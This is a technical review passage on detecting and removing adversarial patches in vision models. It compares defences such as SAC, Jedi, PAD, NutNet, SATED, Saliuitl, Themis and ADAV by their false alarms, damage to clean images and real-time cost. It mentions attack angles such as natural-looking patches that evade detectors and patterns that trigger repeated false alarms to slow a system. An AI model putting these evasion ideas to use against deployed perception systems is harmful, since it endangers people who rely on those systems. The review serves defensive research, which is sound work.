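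A detector can rule out shadows and background texture fairly well by covering each candidate region and checking whether the output changes, because they rarely determine the output. This test does not work well for the main object.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat sitting on a keyboard, with a plant in the corner. The cat provides 20 units of evidence for "cat", the keyboard provides 6 for "keyboard", and the plant has no effect. An attacker then adds a patch that provides 30 units for "toaster". Covering one region at a time gives the following results:

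- **Clean photograph, plant covered:** the label stays "cat".
- **Clean photograph, cat covered:** the label changes from "cat" to "keyboard".
- **Attacked photograph, patch covered:** the label changes from "toaster" to "cat".

The test correctly rules out the plant. But the label changes both when the defence covers the cat and when it covers the patch, and the change alone doesn't show which label is right. If the defence treats every change as proof of an attack, it will flag the clean photograph and may return "keyboard" as the corrected label.

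Even when the region does contain a patch, masking it may change the label to another wrong one. In an example from *Jujutsu*, the classifier labelled an attacked image of a drumstick "toaster". Masking the suspicious region removed the effect of the patch, but the label then became "monitor" because the mask also hid content the classifier needed. The label was correct only after a generative network filled in the region.

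With an object detector, covering a patch that hides a person makes a new box appear. A defence against hiding attacks can therefore respond only to new boxes and ignore lost ones, which result from covering a real person.

Feng and colleagues train their second kind of pattern, the woodpecker, to counteract a patch. The defence adds a woodpecker to the image and raises an alarm only if the detector then finds a new object. It flagged 1.4% of clean images, compared with 4.9% for the canary, but this rule may not explain the whole difference because the two patterns differ in other ways too. In one false alarm, the woodpecker led the detector to report a small area near the image border as a person.

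The rule does not help against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, because covering such a patch removes a false box just as covering a real object removes a true one. To tell these cases apart, a defence needs other evidence, such as the transplant test or a language model's judgement of what the region shows.

### Natural-looking patches and the overlap of scores

A detector can also miss a patch that resembles ordinary content. A defender can lower the threshold to catch it, but the detector will then flag more clean regions too.

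A simple model shows how quickly false alarms can increase. Suppose the scores of clean regions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for noise-like patches have a mean of 3 and those for natural-looking patches a mean of 1, both with the same spread as clean regions. The table gives the threshold needed to catch 90% of each kind of patch.

| Kind of patch | Threshold | Clean regions above it |
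|---|---|---|
| Noise-like | 1.72 | 4% |
| Natural-looking | −0.28 | 61% |

Even the first threshold is a problem if the defence checks many regions. In an image with 20 regions, an average of 0.9 clean regions would pass, and later steps such as grouping and covering would have to reject them. At the second threshold, about 12 would pass.

A QR code is an extreme case. Sharma and colleagues describe adversarial patches that start from a QR pattern so that people will think they are harmless. An ordinary QR code has much the same contrast, texture and entropy, so a map of pixel statistics is unlikely to distinguish the two. A gradient map might, because the ordinary code should have little influence on the label.

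Sharma and colleagues report that the better the QR patches were hidden, the less effective they became, because strong attacks need large changes with few restrictions. They add that Liu and colleagues dispute this trade-off and designed patches meant to be both natural-looking and strong.

Measurements on natural-looking patches are mixed. Feng and colleagues tested local gradient smoothing with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On photographs of printed patches, with YOLOv2 as the detector, the score was 0.841 for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 0.181 for a natural-looking one. But on digital images, the natural-looking patch was slightly easier to detect, with a score of 0.665 compared with 0.585. A patch that looks natural to a person won't necessarily have low values on a particular saliency map.

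Byrd Victorica and colleagues found a smaller drop for the version of SpaNN they trained without attacked images. On pedestrian photographs with one patch, its accuracy with 20 thresholds was 96.2% against the patch by Thys and colleagues and 87.5% against a patch from *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which uses an image-generating model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures.

SAC, the defence introduced in *Segment and Complete*, shows the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching patches. It uses a trained segmentation network rather than a saliency map to outline patches, then extends the outline to a square and removes the content. Feng and colleagues found that SAC flagged only 0.4% of clean images. Its F1 score was 0.828 on the kinds of attack used in its training but 0.037 on other kinds, of which it caught only about 2%. *Diffusion to Confusion* also reports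 that its patches defeat SAC, and suggests that SAC may fail because it learned from noise-like patches.

Retraining can make such a detector more sensitive but also more prone to false positives. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) compares the regular version of SAC, trained on patches filled with random noise, with an enhanced version trained on different data. On faces with patches covering 8% of the image, the enhanced version outlined patches better but was more likely to cover the eyes and nose too, which made the person harder for the face recognition model to identify. In a dodging attack, the attacker wants to avoid being recognised, so this false positive helps the attack succeed.

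## How false alarms are measured and how they damage clean images

A false positive may mask a strip of pavement or a face, or change a correct label to a wrong one, and no single measure captures all of these effects. Some researchers measure how far the mask extends beyond a real patch. Others run the defence on clean images and count the outputs it makes incorrect. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same defence.

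### Masks that extend beyond the patch

Jing and colleagues take the first approach, using the two ratios introduced earlier. The pixel ratio is the share of masked pixels that lie outside the patch. The image ratio is the share of images in which these pixels exceed 10% of the correctly masked ones, a threshold chosen so that small errors along the edge of the patch don't count.

The pixel ratio adds up the pixels of all images before dividing, so images with large masks have the most influence. Suppose a defence masks 1,000 pixels in one image, 950 of them on the patch, and 9,000 pixels in another, 1,000 of them on the patch. The first image has 50 false-positive pixels, fewer than the 95 allowed, and the second has 8,000. The image ratio is 50% and the pixel ratio is 80.5%.

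Jing and colleagues applied these measures to five defences on pedestrian photographs containing patches. The defences included their own method, SATED, and NutNet, which covers the regions that an autoencoder trained on clean images reconstructs badly. The table gives the results for a patch that looks like a flower. Patch recall is the share of patches that the mask covers at least half of. Precision is the share of an image's masked pixels that lie on the patch, averaged over all images.

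| Defence | FP pixel ratio | FP image ratio | Patch recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.44% | 5.90% | 4.11% | 57.93% |
| Jedi | 80.06% | 14.58% | 5.19% | 3.25% |
| PAD | 61.53% | 87.50% | 55.19% | 40.22% |
| NutNet | 63.61% | 99.65% | 85.42% | 44.79% |
| SATED | 1.35% | 1.04% | 84.82% | 96.57% |

PAD and NutNet found many of the patches but also covered clean content in most images. SAC and Jedi covered clean content in far fewer images, but they rarely covered the patch. A defence that never masked anything would have an image ratio (the share of images in which clean content is covered) of 0%, so the ratio means little without recall.

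Assuming that an empty mask counts as zero precision, Jedi must have left more than 80% of the images unmasked. If an image has a mask but no noticeable false positives, at least 91% of the masked pixels must lie on the patch. Jedi's average precision was 3.25%, so at most 3.6% of the images can meet this condition. Since 85.4% of the images had no noticeable false positives, the rest of that group must have had no mask. By the same reasoning, SAC placed an accurate mask in more than half of the images, but the mask was usually too small to cover half of the patch.

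The balance changes with the patch. On the patch Jing and colleagues label P1, NutNet's recall fell to 7.7% while its image ratio stayed at 95.1%, so it was mostly covering clean content and missing the attack. In a test on street scenes with noise-like patches, all five defences found every patch, but their image ratios were 98% to 100% for Jedi, PAD and NutNet, 33.2% for SAC and 0% for SATED. Jedi's low ratio on the flower patch therefore doesn't mean that it masks accurately.

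These figures all come from attacked images, and the measures don't work as well on clean ones. Without a patch, no masked pixel can be correct, so a single masked pixel makes the image a false positive. The pixel ratio is then 100% whether the defence covers one pixel or the whole picture. On clean images, a tester needs to know how often the defence masks anything and how much of the image it covers. Jing and colleagues report only detection scores for clean images.

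In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compute the intersection over union (IoU) between masks and patches in two ways, by pooling the pixels of all images and by averaging the images' separate scores. Suppose two images each have a patch of 1,000 pixels. The mask fits the first patch exactly, but in the second image it covers the patch and 9,000 other pixels. The IoUs are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55, but the pooled IoU is only 0.18. A pooled value below the average therefore suggests large masks on the background, and Zheng and colleagues found this pattern for PAD.

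The comparison is a rough guide. NutNet showed the opposite pattern, although Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that it tends to mistake background for patches. Large patches are easier to outline and contribute more pixels, so they can raise the pooled value even when a defence makes many errors.

### SATED and the check against the scene

Jing and colleagues designed SATED to use the meaning of a region, which a map of entropy or activations doesn't capture. It relies on a multimodal language model, which takes both text and images as input, and needs no training on patches. It works as follows:

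1. Describe an adversarial patch to the model in words: it covers a limited area, aims to mislead a vision system, and differs from the scene in meaning and style.
2. Ask the model to scan the whole image for regions that fit the description.
3. Ask what each region shows and how it relates to its surroundings. If the two are related, the model reconsiders whether the region is a patch.
4. Have the model explain its decision, mark each remaining patch with a box and a point, and write an instruction for removing it.
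5. Pass the boxes and points to a segmentation model, which draws the mask.
6. Fill the mask with an image-generating model that follows the written instruction.

In step 3, the model should recognise that a face belongs on a person and a shop window belongs in a street, even if both have busy textures. Jing and colleagues measured the effect of this step by removing it.

| Patch | FP pixel ratio without check | FP pixel ratio with check | FP image ratio without check | FP image ratio with check |
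|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur | 4.42% | 3.70% | 5.21% | 4.86% |
| Shaymin | 6.73% | 2.51% | 3.82% | 2.43% |
| P2 | 2.13% | 1.52% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
| P3 | 3.25% | 1.22% | 1.74% | 0.35% |

The check lowered the pixel ratio for every patch but cleared few images. The percentages fit a test set of 288 photographs, the size of INRIA's, so the check cleared one image for Ivysaur, four each for Shaymin and P3, and none for P2. Even without it, SATED had noticeable false positives in only 5.2% of the Ivysaur images, compared with 88.2% for PAD. Most of the improvement over PAD must therefore come from the earlier steps, in which the model already uses learned information about ordinary scenes.

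SATED's results come from its own developers, and an independent test might be less favourable. The comparison with PAD is more convincing than most, because Jing and Wang also developed PAD and were reporting a weakness in their own earlier work. The test patches were mostly bright shapes pasted over people, which closely fit the description in step 1. A cartoon on a T-shirt or a mural on a wall might fit it too. SATED had little effect on detection in clean photographs. The detector Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision (mAP) of 97.0% with SATED and 97.1% without any defence, but mAP does not measure whether SATED painted over a mural.

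### Clean images that lose their correct output

Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured damage by its effect on the output when they compared Saliuitl with other defences. They sorted the attacked images by whether the attack had succeeded. They report the recovery rate on the successful attacks and the lost prediction rate, the share of outputs that the defence makes wrong, on the clean versions of the same images. They also use two further measures:

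- **Inflicted attack rate:** the share of images with an unsuccessful patch for which the defence makes the output wrong.
- **Clean normalised precision:** the mAP on clean images with the defence, divided by the mAP without it. A value of 1 means no loss.

The inflicted attack rate measures a harm that the other measures miss. If a patch fails to hide a person but the defence then covers the person's body, the attacker succeeds because of the defence. This could happen often, since the single patch failed in 77% of the INRIA photographs. Tarchoun and colleagues reported an inflicted attack rate of 2.8% for Jedi, which they called the "lost prediction rate".

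The next table gives the single-patch results. Its precision column comes from a separate comparison, in which Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose each defence's settings again.

| Defence | INRIA: recovered | INRIA: lost | INRIA: clean normalised precision | ImageNet: recovered | ImageNet: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 59.1% | 1.5% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 0.7% |
| Themis | 22.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.9% | 0.4% |
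| NutNet | 31.8% | 15.2% | 0.88 | 90.9% | 6.8% |
| PAD | 31.8% | 30.3% | 0.63 | 88.4% | 20.7% |
| Jedi | 30.3% | 45.5% | 0.64 | 81.0% | 9.9% |

As in the SpaNN test, the INRIA figures come from only 66 successfully attacked images and their clean versions. Jedi restored 20 attacked outputs and spoiled 30 clean ones, PAD restored 21 and spoiled 20, and Saliuitl restored 39 and spoiled one. With so few images, small differences mean little. Themis spoiled no clean outputs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%, so the test can't show whether Themis or Saliuitl is safer on clean photographs. Both defences also lost few predictions in the much larger ImageNet test, which had about 33,000 successful attacks.

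Saliuitl's detection stage and Themis's output check leave many clean images alone, whereas PAD and Jedi mask whatever survives their thresholds and clean-up steps.

A defence can also add errors without losing a prediction. Object Seeker, which splits the image along a series of lines and combines the objects detected in the parts, recovered 65.2% of the attacked INRIA images and lost no clean ones. However, Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that it produced many duplicate boxes and boxes for objects that didn't exist. For detectors, they call an attack successful if an object from the original output no longer has a matching box. If they judge lost predictions the same way, their rate of lost predictions doesn't include extra boxes.

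### Why two tests of Jedi disagree

Jing and colleagues found that Jedi did almost no harm on clean images. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 96.6% with Jedi and 97.1% without it. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested Jedi on INRIA photographs, but found that it spoiled almost half of the clean images.

The choice of score explains part of the gap. If a photograph shows ten people and the defence makes the detector miss one, the detector has found 90% of the people, but the whole image counts as a lost prediction. The choice of score can't explain all of the gap, because Jedi's clean normalised precision is also based on mAP and was only 0.64.

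Chance doesn't explain the loss either. A rate of 30 in 66 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the loss is heavy even at the low end. On Pascal VOC, where about 1,400 attacks succeeded, Jedi again lost 45.5% of predictions. How the images were selected may matter more. Patches probably succeed most often where the detector was least certain of the object, which is also where a stray mask is most likely to change the output. A random set of clean photographs might therefore show less damage.

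The detectors differed too. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used YOLOv2, which Jing and colleagues did not test. Zheng and colleagues ran Jedi with its published settings on both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, using 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO. Average precision for people fell from 82.2% to 77.4% on YOLOv2 and from 96.9% to 93.5% on Faster R-CNN. The loss was larger on YOLOv2, but still far smaller than the one Byrd Victorica and colleagues found.

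The settings probably account for much of the remaining difference. Jedi's autoencoder scores each pixel, and those above a threshold enter the mask. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original threshold, which produce larger masks, and chose the setting with the highest recovery rate minus lost prediction rate. Jedi's best result was about −15 percentage points, worse than the zero it would have scored by doing nothing. In the test by Jing and colleagues, Jedi applied no mask to most images with a flower patch, and it can't do much harm when it rarely masks anything.

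PAD's results suggest that settings don't fully explain why damage to clean images differs between tests. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD lowered YOLOv2's average precision on clean images by less than a point, but its clean normalised precision in Byrd Victorica and colleagues' test was 0.63. The settings they tried for PAD included the default. If the default had left clean images almost intact, they would have chosen it unless it did very badly on attacked ones.

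This could be because the studies use different reference outputs. Byrd Victorica and colleagues treat YOLOv2's output on the untouched image as correct, and they average precision over all object classes. If a mask hides a car that YOLOv2 had found behind a pedestrian, this apparently counts as an error. The other two studies seem to compare the output with the dataset's labels, since their undefended scores are below 100%. INRIA's labels cover only people, so a mask over the car wouldn't affect those scores.

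The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is probably the best guide to Jedi's effect on a system that only needs to find people, since they weren't promoting a defence of their own. The following results on clean images are averaged over 11 detectors.

| Defence | Average precision for people, clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
| SAC | 92.7% |
| PAD | 91.4% |
| Z-Mask | 91.0% |
| NutNet | 89.4% |
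| Jedi | 87.9% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 86.6% |

The result for local gradient smoothing applies to a modified version that fills the marked regions instead of darkening them in proportion to their gradients. The averages also don't show how results differ between detectors. On one transformer-based detector, the score fell from 92.2% to 84.7% with Jedi and to 86.3% with NutNet. Jing and colleagues also found that NutNet reduced the score of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 94.8% to 90.8%, but reduced that of Faster R-CNN by only 0.1 points.

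### How a face can disappear without lowering the score

A detection score depends on how well the predicted boxes match the correct ones, so it may not change when a defence damages the image inside them. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 100 by 300 pixels and a defence blacks out a 40 by 50 area covering the face. This removes less than 7% of the box, and the detector can still detect the pedestrian from the torso and legs. Even if the new box leaves out the top 50 rows, its IoU with the correct box is 0.83, well above the usual requirement of 0.5, so the score stays the same even though nobody can now identify the person.

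Covering a shop window affects a pedestrian detection score even less, because the test data has no labelled box for the window. Covering background can raise the score if it hides something the detector had mistaken for a person. This may be why YOLOv8's mAP on clean images was slightly higher with NutNet (96.8%) than without it (96.4%), though such a small difference could have other causes.

Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is more sensitive to lost background. Jing and colleagues tested it on street scenes with a patch of 150 by 300 pixels. The average IoU over the classes was 55.4% without a defence, 55.5% with PAD, 52.3% with NutNet and 51.7% with Jedi. All three defences found every patch, but their masks appear to have removed so much else that segmentation of the attacked images barely changed with PAD and got worse with NutNet and Jedi.

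False positives can also become large enough to affect detection. NutNet found 85% of the flower patches, but all three detectors in the main comparison by Jing and colleagues performed worse with it than without it. DETR's mAP on these images fell from 90.8% to 77.8%. Some of this loss may have come from covering the patch itself, which lay on the person's body. The result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where NutNet had the highest average score of nine defences on attacked images. The two groups used different patches and possibly different settings.

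Zheng and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well the object detector finds the attacked object, because accurate masks don't guarantee good detection. In their test, NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, located patches best, but NutNet protected detection best. Judging by detection is reasonable for a system with one task, such as braking for pedestrians. It is a poor guide for surveillance footage that people will also use to identify someone or read a sign, for which the false-positive ratios are more informative.

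Excessive masking can even improve detection scores. Zheng and colleagues also tested a patch that makes detectors report a person in photographs without people. Lower scores are better in this test, and PAD and NutNet both scored a perfect 0 on all six detectors, but so would a defence that blacked out the entire photograph.

Tests with printed patches revealed errors that PAD's digital results had not shown. Many other defences overtook PAD on 540 frames filmed with a phone. Zheng and colleagues inspected PAD's masks and found that it removed the patches but often mistook people for patches too.

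### Black fill and inpainting

The harm from a mask also depends on what replaces the masked pixels. A black rectangle removes the original content and adds four sharp edges. Inpainting is meant to avoid these edges, but simple methods can leave a smear that is also unnatural input for a model.

Jing and colleagues compared three ways of filling the same SATED masks. The older inpainting method spreads nearby colours inwards, and the generative method is SATED's own. The table gives mAP for YOLOv8, and OBJ is the patch by Thys and colleagues. For comparison, the table also includes PAD's scores with its own masks and black fill.

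| Patch | No defence | PAD, black | SATED masks, black | SATED masks, older inpainting | SATED masks, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 56.7% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| P1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| P2 | 50.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| P3 | 51.8% | 78.7% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 91.8% |

Generative inpainting gave the best result for every patch, but the older method did worse than black fill on OBJ and P1. On P3, SATED's masks with black fill scored only 0.9 points higher than PAD, and the generative fill added 12.2, so much of SATED's detection lead on that patch comes from the fill. On P1, its better masks contributed more.

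Zheng and colleagues found that the fill made little difference overall. Black did better than grey. Inpainting helped some defences and not others, which is consistent with the mixed results for older inpainting in the table. Their benchmark used the defences' own masks, which often missed part of the patch or covered people, and a better fill can't repair either error. They argue that slow, precise restoration is unnecessary because the purpose is to remove the patch's effect.

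When the mask covers clean content, generative inpainting may hide the damage. A black rectangle over a face is obvious, but a generative model might paint in a plausible face that belongs to nobody, and the detection score would be excellent. If the image will serve as evidence, the black rectangle is probably safer.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most tests use equal numbers of attacked and clean images, but a deployed camera may almost never see a patch. Suppose one image in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images. Among 10,000 images, it raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

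0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

An operator would therefore check about 112 alarms for each real attack. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 8%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 47%. At the lowest false-alarm rate reported for *Jujutsu*, 0.08% with a detection rate of 91.9%, about 10% of alarms would be real.

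False alarms are harder to manage in video. A camera that takes one image per second produces 86,400 a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means 864 false alarms a day. They are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a hedge or a patterned wall that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it in the next frame too. Voting over several frames removes random errors but not errors that persist while the hedge is in view.

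For a defence that changes the image automatically, the equivalent question is how many correct outputs it spoils for each attack it repairs. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that most real inputs will contain no patch, which makes a low lost prediction rate extremely important. If a share r of images is successfully attacked, the defence repairs more outputs than it spoils only when

r × recovery rate > (1 − r) × lost prediction rate

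The smallest share that satisfies this is the lost prediction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The table gives this share for the single-patch results above.

| Defence | Attacked share needed to break even, INRIA | Attacked share needed to break even, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | 0% | 0.4% |
| Saliuitl | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| NutNet | 32% | 7% |
| PAD | 49% | 19% |
| Jedi | 60% | 11% |

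If one image in 10,000 were attacked, even Themis would spoil about 42 ImageNet labels for each one it repaired. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, but a driver might accept many small errors to prevent one attack that hides a pedestrian. The calculation also uses settings that Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose based on the recovery rate minus the lost prediction rate, which gives attacked and clean images equal weight. An operator who expects few attacks would choose a stricter setting. In Saliuitl, this means requiring a higher detection score before repair begins, which would spoil fewer clean images but let more attacks through.

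## The cost of computing saliency maps in real time

At 30 frames a second, a defence has about 33 ms to process each frame. Suppose a model's forward pass takes 10 ms and a backward pass to the pixels takes about as long. One gradient map needs both passes, so it takes about 20 ms. If the defence then covers a region and runs the model again, the total rises to about 30 ms, which leaves about 3 ms for thresholding, grouping and filling the mask.

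SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, which take 1,000 ms, and 30 new frames arrive in that time. SentiNet computes only a few maps, but its transplant test adds 2,000 ms because it classifies 100 images with the candidate region pasted in and 100 more with noise in its place. A graphics processor (GPU) can shorten the delay by running several copies at once, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Gradient maps also take more memory, because the backward pass needs activations that an ordinary forward pass could discard.

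Delay and frame rate are separate limits. A system that works on several frames in parallel can deliver 30 results a second even if each one arrives 200 ms late. The delay may not matter for counting visitors, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time.

### A gradient map only when the output changes

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* describes ADAV, which saves time by computing a gradient map only when the detector's output changes sharply. ADAV relies on the fact that most objects in a road scene don't vanish within half a second. It works as follows:

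1. Run the object detector, YOLOv5s, on the current frame. Its raw output is a list of 25,200 possible boxes.
2. Compute the mean squared error between this output and the stored output from half a second earlier. If the error is below a threshold k, accept the current output and stop.
3. Otherwise, use guided backpropagation to differentiate the error with respect to every pixel. The resulting map marks the pixels that contributed most to the change.
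4. Add up the map's values in overlapping blocks of 20 by 20 pixels.
5. Paint every block whose sum exceeds a second threshold, n, in a neutral colour, and run the detector again.

ADAV sets the second threshold separately for each image:

n = median + λ × interquartile range

The interquartile range is the gap between the first and third quartiles of the block sums, and λ is a constant. If the median is 10, the interquartile range is 4 and λ is 5, then n is 30. If a sudden change in light doubles every sum, n doubles to 60 and no additional block exceeds it. A patch raises the sums of only a few blocks, so it barely affects the median and those blocks stand out.

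The small blocks also limit the damage from errors, since wrongly covering one removes only 400 pixels, about 0.1% of a 640-by-640 frame. When ADAV covers a patch, it stores the repaired output rather than the attacked one as the baseline for later comparisons.

These safeguards may not help when a real object appears suddenly. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van changes the output in one place, so the blocks on the pedestrian could become the outliers. ADAV might then cover a person the detector had just found. A single new object may not raise the error above k, but the published tests don't isolate this case.

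On an NVIDIA T4 GPU, with inputs of about 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5s ran at 63 frames a second without a defence. With ADAV it ran at 56 on clean frames and 20 on attacked ones, which is too slow for the 30-frame-a-second dashcam videos in the test. ADAV raised mAP on attacked videos from 0.22 to 0.36 and lowered it on clean videos from 0.46 to 0.44. Local gradient smoothing scored 0.30 on attacked videos and 0.38 on clean ones, and ran at 35 frames a second on both.

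ADAV's first stage raises many false alarms. For larger patches, the paper reports 88% accuracy, 83% precision and 95% recall, which together imply that the first stage flagged about 19% of unpatched frames. The speed of 56 frames a second is too high to include computing that many gradient maps, so it probably describes frames that skipped the second stage. If the flagged 19% took 50 ms each, the average clean frame would take about 24 ms, which is within the budget, but each flagged frame would exceed it.

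### Reusing the forward pass

Activation maps don't need a backward pass, so their cost comes from searching the map and running the model again. SpaNN only searches the map. Byrd Victorica and colleagues timed it on a T4 GPU with Intel Xeon processors and found that its running time grew almost linearly with the number of thresholds but did not depend on the number of patches. They consider ten thresholds a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

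Clean images took slightly longer to process than patched ones because their activations are more even, which slows the clustering. This is a disadvantage for a live camera, where nearly every frame is clean.

Themis runs the model once more for each patch candidate, so if each run takes 10 ms, three candidates would raise the total from 10 ms to 40 ms. Han and colleagues found that checking every frame took 3.3 times as long as running the detector alone, and they designed hardware and a processing schedule to reduce that time.

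One way to save time is to search the map while the model is still running. The map comes from the first layer, so a dedicated circuit can search it for candidate patches while the later layers run. When the search window moves by one column, the circuit updates its sum by subtracting the column that leaves and adding the one that enters. For a window of 20 by 20 cells, it reads 40 cells instead of 400. The search took less than 0.5% as long as the repeated model runs.

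Themis hardware also reuses features that are too far from a covered region to change, and recomputes only those the region can affect. For a 50-by-50-pixel region, it recomputes a 53-by-53 area in one early layer, and this area grows in later layers as receptive fields widen. Reuse shortened runs on masked images by 53% on average, with reductions of 74% for the detector Faster R-CNN and 29% for RetinaNet. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to network depth.

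Finally, Themis fully checks only every tenth frame, called a key frame. For the frames in between, it moves the mask by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has shifted. If one frame in ten takes 3.3 times as long and the rest take the normal time, the average time per frame rises by 23%. The measured increase was 16% to 25%, depending on the detector. A faster mode also moves the key frame's features, which skips most of the detector's computation on the other frames. Han and colleagues report about 36 frames a second in the standard mode and 59 in the faster one, and say that skipping checks lowered the detection rate by less than 5%.

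Checking only key frames also prolongs mistakes. At 30 frames a second, Themis would carry a wrongly placed mask forward for nine more frames, so a false positive would last a third of a second instead of 33 ms. A patch that appears just after a key frame could go unmasked for up to nine frames before the next check.

The speeds of 36 and 59 frames a second come from a simulated chip, but Han and colleagues also ran Themis on an FPGA, a chip that a developer can reconfigure for a particular task. On the FPGA, the detector YOLOv2 ran at 24 frames a second without a defence, 22 with Themis and 35 in the faster mode. The custom circuits added 1.08% to the hardware. A developer who uses an ordinary GPU can still limit the checks to key frames but loses the dedicated search circuit, and the search takes a noticeable share of the time on a GPU.

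*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar schedule to protect a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The defence looks for regions that persistently attract the model's attention, and discounts attention that the position of the robot's arm and gripper can explain. It then tries several edits of each remaining region and compares the model's responses.

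Each edit requires another model run, so RECLAIM makes a full comparison only at intervals. In between, it checks whether the current edit is still suitable and returns to the unaltered image if it isn't. The average decision took 549 ms, compared with about 2.4 seconds for an accelerated version of PAD. A 549 ms delay may be acceptable for a slow robot arm, but it is about 16 times the interval between frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

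### What a false alarm costs when recovery is slow

Saliuitl tries to recover an image only after its detection stage flags it. Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out that most earlier recovery methods run their whole procedure on every image, although few images in practice contain a patch.

Suppose a forward pass takes 10 ms, detection adds 15 ms, and recovery takes up to 20 steps, each needing 30 ms to inpaint the image and rerun the model. A frame without an alarm takes 25 ms, and one that goes through every step takes 625 ms. If 1% of frames trigger an alarm and go through every step, the average is 31 ms, just within the budget. Running all 20 steps on every frame would take more than 600 ms per frame.

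A false alarm causes a delay that the average doesn't show. The flagged frame overruns its 33 ms limit by 592 ms, and each later clean frame makes up only 8 ms. A system that processes every frame would need 71 frames, or 2.4 seconds, to catch up. If it skips frames instead, it has to skip about 18 and could miss an object unrelated to the alarm in that time.

Consecutive false alarms are worse than isolated ones. If a hedge triggers the first stage in every frame, the system slows to 1.6 frames a second for as long as the hedge is in view. An attacker might cause this slowdown deliberately with a pattern that triggers the alarm without changing the model's output.

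With a classifier, a false alarm can also take Saliuitl longer to process than a real attack. Saliuitl stops early if a repair changes the label. Repairing a patch may do this, but repairing a clean background rarely does, so a false alarm may take many more steps.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared running times on a T4 GPU. With few thresholds, Saliuitl's running time was close to Themis's. With many, it could take longer than Object Seeker or PatchCleanser, which systematically mask large parts of the image. Saliuitl's running time grew linearly with the number of thresholds because the researchers used the same set for detection and recovery.

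### Maps of image statistics

A map computed from pixel values doesn't require running the model, but some of these maps take far longer to compute than a gradient map. Local gradient smoothing is among the fastest methods. *Beyond Crash* (2026) measured it at an average of 10.7 ms per frame in a driving system that processes 20 frames a second, which is close to the 13 ms or so it added in the ADAV test.

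Wang and colleagues timed six defences on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The table gives their results for YOLOv3 on INRIA's pedestrian photographs. The last column shows how many frames a camera running at 30 frames per second would capture in the time each defence took.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Frames arriving meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| SAC | 0.19 | 6 |
| Jedi | 2.85 | 86 |
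| Object Seeker | 4.23 | 127 |
| PAD | 5.76 | 173 |
| APEX | 7.39 | 222 |

Across all detectors and datasets, APEX took between 6.9 and 9.2 seconds. Finding the patch accounted for 63% of the time and inpainting for 30%. Cropping reduced APEX's false positives on colour patches, but cropping and searching the INRIA photographs took 4.17 seconds, compared with 2.44 for searching the whole image, presumably because most photographs produced several crops.

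Running APEX on eight GPUs reduced its average time to 1.21 seconds per image, but each GPU worked on a different image, so the wait for any one image was no shorter. The extra GPUs could speed up the processing of recorded footage, but they wouldn't give a car the result for an individual image any sooner when it needs to brake.

Published running times for the same defence can differ widely. PAD took 4 to 6 seconds in tests by Wang and colleagues, but Zheng and colleagues report about 30 seconds per image. Differences in hardware, image size and code could all contribute, so comparisons within one test are more reliable than those between tests.

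### PatchBlock and other faster methods

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed a defence for small computers in cameras, robots and vehicles. It runs on the main processor and leaves the GPU free for the model. PatchBlock works in three stages:

1. Divide the image into overlapping windows, 50 pixels wide in the recommended setting, and compute the mutual information between each window and its neighbours.
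2. Find the most unusual windows with an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data repeatedly and treats windows that a few splits can separate from the rest as outliers. PatchBlock chooses the splits deliberately instead of at random, which takes fewer of them.
3. Simplify those windows with singular value decomposition, which breaks a window down into patterns of decreasing strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, with 85% to 90% of the information, and discards the rest.

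Comparing each window only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the time to compute mutual information from about 250 ms to 60 ms on a laptop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that patches have unusually high mutual information. This supports the formulas in *PAD* and APEX, which score such regions highly, over the explanation that a patch shares little information with its surroundings.

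The next table gives the time per image, with ResNet-50 as the model for the smaller images.

| Device | PatchBlock, 224 × 224 pixels | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 pixels | PatchBlock, 416 × 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda Tensorbook (laptop) | 74 ms | 18 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 1,384 ms |

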